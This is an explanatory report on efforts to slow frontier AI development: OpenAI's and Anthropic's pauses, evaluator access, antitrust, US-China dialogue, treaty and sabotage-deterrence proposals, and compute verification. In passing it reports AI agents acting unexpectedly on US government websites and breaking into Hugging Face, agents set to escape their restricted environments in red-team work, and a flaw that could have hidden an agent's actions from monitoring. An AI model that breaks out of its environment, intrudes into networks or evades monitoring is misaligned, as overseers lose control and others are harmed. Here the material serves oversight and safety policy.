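On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its latest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. ChatGPT and its other public services continued as normal. The company said it would abandon the interrupted training run and start a new one with more work on alignment. That day it also disclosed that some of its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected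 to pause again.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this publicly on 23 October, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. In the meantime, it had set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* specifies that the company restarted internal use of its most advanced models and their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

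The halt lasted 11 days counting from the incident, or six counting from the announcement. OpenAI set the condition for resuming and decided for itself when it had met it, though there was reason to want an outside check. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

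It is unclear how rivals responded. Reuters does not mention any competitor stopping while OpenAI was paused or speeding up after it resumed. Anthropic planned to start its next big training run in November, but it has not said that the date is tied to OpenAI's. Companies rarely publish their training schedules, so a rival could have sped up or slowed down without the public finding out.

The delay in announcing the resumption matters more for any future agreement. OpenAI had not promised anyone that it would stay paused, so restarting quietly broke no commitment. But rivals that had paused on condition that OpenAI did too, and relied on its public statements, would have held back for 22 days after it restarted. The Soviet Union, by contrast, announced its 1961 resumption of nuclear testing a day in advance.

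### Evaluators and a White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, a few days after President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The accord is voluntary. Amodei later wrote that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

In October, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

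Evaluators with broad enough access could greatly shorten the detection lag. An evaluator inside OpenAI on 1 October might have known about the resumption the same day. Whether rivals would have known depends on what evaluators may publish and how soon, so a right to request publication delays could matter as much as access to the building. Evaluators could also report only whether a company was keeping its promise, without revealing how capable its models were. That would avoid the danger Armstrong and colleagues found in letting racing teams see one another's capabilities.

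### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and this time Anthropic slowed down without an accident prompting it. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a vast amount of data, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier and now had new shareholders to answer to.

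Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if the work was not ready by January. According to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), the company planned to move more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It was also starting to check major new algorithms before using them in training, to see how they affected alignment and how easily people could monitor the resulting models.

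Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes a much longer wait for legislation, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait is one of five principles, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing. Under the pacing principle, the government could block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

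Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay for OpenAI the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz adds that the limits would change over time. These were proposals for the industry, whereas Anthropic had delayed a training run of its own.

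OpenAI had not yet turned its general support for pacing into a detailed plan. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favoured combining collective action by developers with government measures, and promised concrete proposals "soon". The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and that he expected difficulty getting all the developers to agree on one.

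| | What it did | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | paused some training for several weeks in the summer; admitted METR staff; delayed pretraining by at least six weeks; adopted a 14-day wait | a verified pause by all frontier developers; the July letter; a legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI | paused some training for two weeks in the summer; halted training again until 1 October; made agreements with four evaluators | the July letter; Amodei's call for pacing; limits on superintelligence |

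Amodei hopes that voluntary steps will spread through a "race to the top". When new recruits join because of a responsible practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to match the evaluators fits his account. But a practice that requires little sacrifice is easier to copy than a decision to delay a model.

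In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting story but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised. His larger complaint is that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which encourages others to race too. He also considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad trade.

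### Is the slowdown too small?

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, he understood the proposal as slowing to about 50 km/h. After the second, he revised that figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

He supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by at most 84 days, and by less if Anthropic used its older models for research during the waits. The same calculation for the legal proposal gives a delay of roughly a year to a year and a half.

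| Wait after each new model | Delay over six generations | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 360 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 540 days | 4 |

The last column assumes that each model needs its predecessor's help and that building it takes no time. Under those extreme conditions, the 14-day wait would limit a developer to 26 generations a year, which is still very fast. At today's speeds the wait has less effect, making the cycle about 8% longer if a new generation takes six months to build. If AI cuts the building time to two weeks, the same wait doubles the length of the cycle.

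Häggström argues that Anthropic should stop whatever its competitors do, a position his camp calls "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

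According to 爱范儿, Amodei puts the gap between the leading American companies at only a few months. If the gap is three months, the six-week delay uses up nearly half of it.

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for alignment research, but by his own figures a leading company is only a few months ahead, so it could not provide that much time alone without falling well behind. Most of the time would have to come from the second and third steps of his plan, which depend on rivals and governments. Häggström is right that Anthropic's voluntary steps are far too small for the danger Amodei describes. Whether a full stop by one company would achieve more depends on whether others would stop too or take its place.

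### Who gains from a slowdown?

Some critics doubt the motives behind the calls for pacing. On 12 September David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to protect its established companies instead of the public.

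Amodei wants the government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market. It predicts that developers of open-source models would suffer most, whatever Amodei's motives.

Anthropic partly met Sacks's challenge eleven weeks later, when it delayed a training run by six weeks without being legally required to. This does not settle whether Anthropic wants regulation to protect itself from competition, because a company might accept a short delay in return for rules that hurt its rivals for years. But some of Amodei's legal proposals would be odd choices for a company seeking that protection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain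 liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have complied with AI legislation. The text of the bills that Anthropic lobbies for will be better evidence of its motives than Amodei's essays.

Self-interest could also favour restraint. Berkowitz suggests that publicly prioritising safety may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, since Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Slowing down to avoid a harsher law is still restraint, though a company may lose interest if the threat fades.

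### Can companies legally agree to slow down?

Unlike navies and nuclear powers, AI companies have to consider competition law when they agree to restrain themselves. In the United States, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as deals to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", meaning that they do not consider whether the deal had any benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could look very much like a restriction on output.

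*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warned that fear of an antitrust investigation might discourage even joint safety testing and information sharing. After Anthropic's June call for a pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argued that antitrust law might prevent such an agreement. Lawfare described a remedy that needs no new law, in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance saying that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help companies that want to share test results, but it would do less for a group that agreed to delay products.

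Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said safety work does not need to wait for one.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The endorsements on 12 September help the subscribers' case because the executives were openly responding to one another. However, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose when to pause and cited their own accidents as the reason. This helps the defence, since companies that respond separately to the same danger have not necessarily made an agreement.

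Antitrust law makes conditional commitments the riskiest kind for companies to offer. In 1963 Kennedy could promise not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. If a chief executive promised to delay a model as long as a competitor did the same, a court might treat the promise as an invitation to form a cartel. One-sided steps such as Anthropic's are legally safer, but they do not bind anyone else. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree with one another.

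## The United States and China on slowing AI

An American law that slowed every American developer would not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Opponents of a slowdown usually raise this objection first. The two governments talk about AI, but they have agreed only on military control and on warning each other about accidents.

### What the two governments have agreed

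In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China had until then resisted saying so publicly, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, while Biden had already forbidden American agencies to use AI to get around launch procedures. Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to give AI that decision.

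The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the trip with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. In September negotiators discussed AI alongside trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But on 26 September both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

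The third understanding came out of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account of the meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI.

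*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September texts side by side. They are nearly identical, but the November accounts differ more.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "super intelligence" | "AI" |
| Next round of the dialogue | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
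| Military AI, November | a human must be involved in major operations | not mentioned |
| Control of AI in general, November | not part of Bessent's announcement | AI must always remain under human control |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use his replacement term, but the Chinese text kept "artificial intelligence". China Central Television reported that when a journalist asked about this, the Foreign Ministry said China respected the American wording.

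The loose wording on military AI matters more. Bessent spoke first of "any" military decision and then of "major" operations. A drone that picks its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Even the stricter version would allow an officer to approve a machine's recommendations without examining them. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

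If American agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into a Chinese network, a quick warning through the incident channel might keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as a deliberate attack. But the country that had lost control of its system would have to send the warning, and it might prefer to keep quiet. Nobody has said publicly which incidents count, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a few days before the Shenzhen meeting.

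None of these understandings limits how fast either country develops AI or how capable its models may become. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. At the September summit Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

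### Did the November dialogue meet?

It is not clear whether the dialogue took place. The Beijing Daily reported that on 8 October the Chinese Foreign Ministry would not give a date or say whether senior officials would attend. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) took this to mean that the dialogue would take place in Shenzhen.

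Trump and Xi discussed AI at the summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails", but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview contains the phrase. Neither government appears to have published a list of delegates, a joint text or anything else from a separate session between officials. If officials did meet, they have not announced any agreed testing methods or rules for the incident channel.

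The Chinese side had wanted more than an exchange of views. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations for 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It listed three subjects for November:

1. a common scale of AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control;
2. rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones, how quickly and with what information, and what to do if a country fails to report;
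3. a place for AI in wider international talks, so that more countries have a say.

The second item would make it mandatory, rather than voluntary, to report accidents through the channel. A country that hid an accident would then be breaking a rule, and its rival would have grounds to complain if it found out. But the agreement would not limit what either country could build.

### What Chinese officials and researchers say

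Chinese leaders speak more readily than Trump about the danger of losing control of AI. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the September summit that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

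Chinese officials also want a different forum. On 28 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but stressed the central role of the United Nations, Xinhua reported. On 16 November, after reports that the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI, his colleague Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, according to the business news outlet Yicai. The coordination among democracies in Amodei's plan would be such a circle. Beijing could easily take it for an attempt to contain China, even if it were meant only to allow more time for safety work.

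Some Chinese researchers have gone further than their government. In March 2024 several of the country's best-known computer scientists, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets warning levels and red lines for dangerous capabilities, much as the American companies' policies do.

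An American negotiator would find people in China who take the risk seriously, but it is harder to find an official Chinese document that proposes slowing down. Human control, in Xi's sense, does not require slowing down. The government's 2025 "AI Plus" plan aims for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

### How much time a lead can buy

Opponents of a slowdown argue that if American companies hold back and Chinese ones do not, the most powerful AI will belong to an authoritarian state that may be less careful with it. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He thinks democracies can slow down, but by no more than their lead over China.

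Estimates of the American lead vary with the method of measurement. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from about four to fourteen months. In late 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best public American ones. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap is wider than the gap measured in public tests.

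Suppose Chinese AI is now where American AI was seven months ago, and both have been advancing at the same speed. If American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, China catches up in seven months. If American companies slow to half speed instead, they lose half a month of their lead each month, so China catches up in fourteen. In both cases, American AI is then seven months behind where it would have been, so spreading out the slowdown does not increase the total delay.

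Seven months is less than the year or two that Amodei wants, and nobody would want to use up the whole lead. A government that insisted on staying three months ahead could delay by only four months, and if it had overestimated the lead by four months, it could not delay at all.

The United States uses chip policy partly to lengthen its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy, that China had ordered few of them and that its own chips were probably many years behind. A longer lead would give the United States more room to slow down. But, as in Jervis's security dilemma, Chinese officials have no reason to assume that it would use the time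 that way, especially when Bessent describes the lead itself as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### Would China slow down too?

The case for a US slowdown depends partly on whether it would also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would, for two reasons. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and would have weaker models to learn from. They would also have worse algorithms and models to steal.

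In general, if the lead is L months and the two countries advance at fractions r (American) and c (Chinese) of their normal speed, China draws level after L/(c − r) months. By then the United States has gained L(1 − r)/(c − r) months. With a lead of seven months:

| American speed | Chinese speed | Months until China draws level | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| stopped | normal | 7 | 7 |
| half | normal | 14 | 7 |
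| half | three-quarters | 28 | 14 |
| half | half | never | half a month every month |

If an American slowdown cut China's speed by even a quarter, it would therefore double the time gained and bring it within Amodei's range. Nobody knows how much it would actually slow China. There is good evidence of large-scale copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That shows the developers found the material useful, but not how much slower they would have been without it.

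The effect would probably also come late. A Chinese company that is seven months behind still has seven months of American advances to copy, and would run short of them only as it got close to the leader. Copying cannot take a follower past the leader, so an American slowdown might do more to stop China from pulling ahead than to stop it from catching up. That is reassuring for people who fear Chinese dominance, but does little for those who think the United States must stay ahead.

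The other reply is that winning the race is worth little if the winner cannot control what it built. On this view, even a lone leader may gain by slowing down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case. How much this persuades a government depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues called enmity.

Whether the United States does better by racing or slowing down can depend on how much it values a safe Chinese AI. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of building advanced AI first if it races, and the winner has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If it slows down, its chance of winning falls to 60% and the chance of disaster falls to 10%. A safe American AI is worth 1 to the United States and a disaster is worth 0. If a safe Chinese AI is worth 0.5, racing is worth 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.67, and slowing down is worth 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.72.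 If a safe Chinese AI is worth nothing, racing is worth 0.63 and slowing down is worth 0.54.

These numbers are invented, and the assumed fall in the risk of disaster is generous, because an American slowdown makes American AI safer but does little about the danger from a Chinese company that keeps racing. If the risk fell only to 20%, racing would be slightly better even in the first case, at 0.67 against 0.64. Shared danger is therefore a much stronger reason for both countries to slow down together than for one to do so alone. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) similarly observed of the September talks that AI threatens both countries but competition still looms over any cooperation.

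### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the research group of Lifland and his colleagues, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in the summer of 2026. *Plan A* proposes an international effort to pace frontier AI development as part of a broader set of policies, with countries coordinating before they impose serious rules at home. A few weeks later, the group suggested that it may be better to start with American rules and then extend them abroad.

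Its *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four such rules, which the group considers promising for an international agreement too, with some changes:

1. a temporary pause in improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally;
2. minimum shares of compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) for serving outside customers, perhaps 70%, and for safety research that companies must publish, perhaps 25%;
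3. a ban on using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ends;
4. a ceiling on the risk each company may create, which outside assessors would estimate.

Some of these rules are far stricter than anything the companies have adopted. Anthropic's waiting period, for instance, is 14 days. The ceiling on risk looks less strict, because Lifland and colleagues give an example of less than 1% existential risk a month, which would add up to as much as 11% a year for each company. They call the fourth rule their best guess at the ideal system, but concede that subjective estimates are easier for an incompetent or ill-intentioned government to abuse.

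If both countries adopted the second rule, either could resume quickly. The rule leaves a developer only 5% of its compute for unpublished work on new capabilities, so a country that abandoned the limits could increase the compute for that work 20-fold without building anything. The other country could do the same as soon as it noticed. This ability to respond in kind would discourage each side from resuming, as long as neither could win before the other noticed.

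The main objection to Plan A is that it needs an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which have not yet publicly defined an AI incident. The group's turn towards domestic rules is a sensible response, but it again raises the risk that the United States would lose its lead over China. A single nine-month wait is longer than the average gap Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models, although the actual delay would be shorter because companies could use older models to keep improving newer ones during the wait.

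### A treaty to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, so it wants to stop AI progress rather than control its pace. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce.

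The draft forbids training any new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires monitoring of training runs above 10²². The limit is about a twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁵ calculations that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same amount of computing.

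Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip from 2022, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. A small undeclared cluster would therefore be a slow way to cheat, unless its owner had much better algorithms.

If a country resumed development, the others could take "protective actions", which might go as far as sabotage or military attack. The draft treats an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to every other country's survival, so a state cannot regain its freedom to race simply by leaving the treaty. The naval powers of the 1930s responded to Japan by building bigger ships, but members of MIRI's treaty would prevent the violator from finishing, because building superintelligence themselves would bring about the disaster they were trying to avoid.

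This plan's weakness is that the most likely violators have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine an American president bombing a Chinese data centre over a suspicious training run, or a Chinese leader believing that one would. The threat becomes credible only if both governments are convinced that superintelligence would kill them, and a government that believed this would have little reason to cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

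### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Like MIRI, they rely on the threat of sabotage, but without a treaty. They argue that a great power will sabotage a rival's AI project before it can produce a system that could dominate that power or escape control. Because each side knows this, neither should, in their view, make a determined bid for superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists.

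The threats escalate in stages. A state would first spy on its rival's projects and might then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on power stations or data centres, and finally strike them with missiles. Ordinary AI development would continue, so a company that resumed training after a pause would provoke an attack only if its rival thought the company was making a bid for dominance.

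The threat of sabotage would make cheating less likely to benefit the cheater, and it does not depend on a rival's promises. But it works only if the saboteur knows when to act. During the Cold War, each side could see a missile launch and had submarines that would survive an attack and retaliate. No comparable event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable to a rival. Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is about this difficulty. A state may wait too long to act, or it may attack a harmless project for fear of being too late. If AI takes over more of the research, states will have less time to decide.

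Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon had more running than before. A damaged data centre takes time to replace, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy and keep elsewhere. The target would also have good reason to hide its next project better, making that project even harder for the rival to judge.

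Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and telling rivals clearly what would provoke an attack. The United States and China could use the incident channel announced in September to tell each other this. Neither government has publicly said what would provoke it to attack.

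## How a limit on AI development could be checked

A treaty, a waiting period and a threat of sabotage all depend on someone finding out what a developer is doing with its computers. That is hard to do from outside, because a company can train a model without releasing it, and training produces no signal like the seismic waves of a nuclear test.

Most proposals count compute, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and few companies have that many. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that compute is easy to quantify, for example in operations per second. An inspector could try to track electricity or algorithms instead, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that these have much broader uses.

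The chips also come from very few makers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory. This bottleneck, which germ weapons lack, means that a government that wanted to follow every new chip would have only a handful of factories to watch.

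Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and making sure monitored chips do only permitted work. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as limits get tighter.

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and update the record after each sale. Inspectors could also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If that worked, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach one afterwards. Secret factories are not yet a serious worry, since a plant able to make frontier chips is too big and complex to hide.

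Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government could locate more. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is a very rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

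Satellite images can reveal big data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they use the same sort of cooling as hospitals and hotels.

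Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States alone has at least 137 large mining sites. The records can shorten the list of possible data centres, but someone then has to visit the sites that remain.

Whether 10 megawatts is good enough depends on the limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap the number of calculations in a training run. At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would reach those caps in the following times:

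| Cap on one training run (calculations) | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's draft treaty) | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 4 weeks |
| 10²⁷ (two proposals) | 8 years |

Satellites could therefore provide much of the monitoring for a cap of 10²⁷, at least for a country that was not trying hard to hide. If a country was determined to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Satellites would be little help with MIRI's cap, which depends on tracking the chips themselves.

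### Finding out what the chips are doing

Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but inspectors in a data centre cannot see whether the machines are answering customers or training a more dangerous model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the two uses leave no physical traces that distinguish them. Inspectors can still count chips, guard monitoring equipment and confirm that machines are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort, which remains reliable when all other measures leave doubts.

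Letting the machines run requires evidence about the calculations themselves. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to get it.

The chips could record their own use. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then log what the chip does. These records would show most clearly how the chips are used, but only if the chips are trustworthy, and neither government will readily trust hardware that its rival designed or made. Some existing chips might need to be replaced.

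Inspectors could attach devices that record the data passing between chips. Large training runs make chips exchange a great deal of data, so the traffic should show whether the chips are doing the work that the owner declared. Both sides could examine the devices beforehand. Some versions would fit existing chips. More ambitious versions, known as FlexHEGs, would block work that an agreement forbids.

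The third method combines sensors with repeated calculations. The owner declares its computing jobs and keeps the code and data. Inspectors pick some jobs at random, rerun parts of them on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. This shows whether the declared work is genuine but can't detect undeclared work. To check for that, power sensors estimate the site's total computing, which should equal the declared amount. Neither measurement is exact, partly because the same calculation can give slightly different answers on different runs, so small violations could go undetected within the margin of error.

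Baker and colleagues also recommend three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and spying. Governments already know how to do all three, but the methods work only if someone talks or makes a mistake. Even the huge Soviet germ weapons programme went more than 14 years without a senior defector. An AI project might need far fewer people, especially if AI does much of the research.

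| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and tracking | who owns chips and where they are | older chips nobody declared; what any chip is doing | technically possible now |
| Satellites and power data | sites above about 10 megawatts | smaller sites; what a site is for | in use now |
| On-site inspection | number of chips; whether they are off | what running chips are calculating | possible now, if governments allow it |
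| Chips that report their own use | what each chip ran | false reports from a compromised chip | unsolved research; may need new chips |
| Devices that record traffic | mismatches with declared work | activity at undeclared sites | needs development and testing |
| Sensors and re-run samples | false declarations; missing compute | small violations | needs better tests and trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | hidden sites and false records | anything insiders keep quiet about | possible now |

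A government would want to use several of these checks at once, since a rival that cheats will look for the weakest one. Perfect records from every declared data centre do little to verify a limit if a rival has a large undeclared one.

### How soon could this work?

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues thought that all six of their methods could eventually work, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until researchers had made substantial progress. The position was roughly the same on 1 December 2026, when David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools were not ready to deploy. David disclaims expertise, but the post's conclusion fits the research papers. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres switch back on,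 so the main loss from not having those tools is the useful work the chips could have done.

The field of checking AI agreements is young, whereas nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya describes an early workshop of about 40 people on checking AI treaties. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on related methods in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, concludes that near-term research and government policy could make future agreements cheaper to check and less of a security worry.

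A partial system might be ready sooner. Inspectors could start by checking only that chips are running approved models for users (inference) and not training new ones. The verification company Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, lists this among the claims it wants developers to be able to prove. Such checks would suit a general pause on training, but Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mainly on them. Checking training is harder, but would let some training continue under agreed limits.

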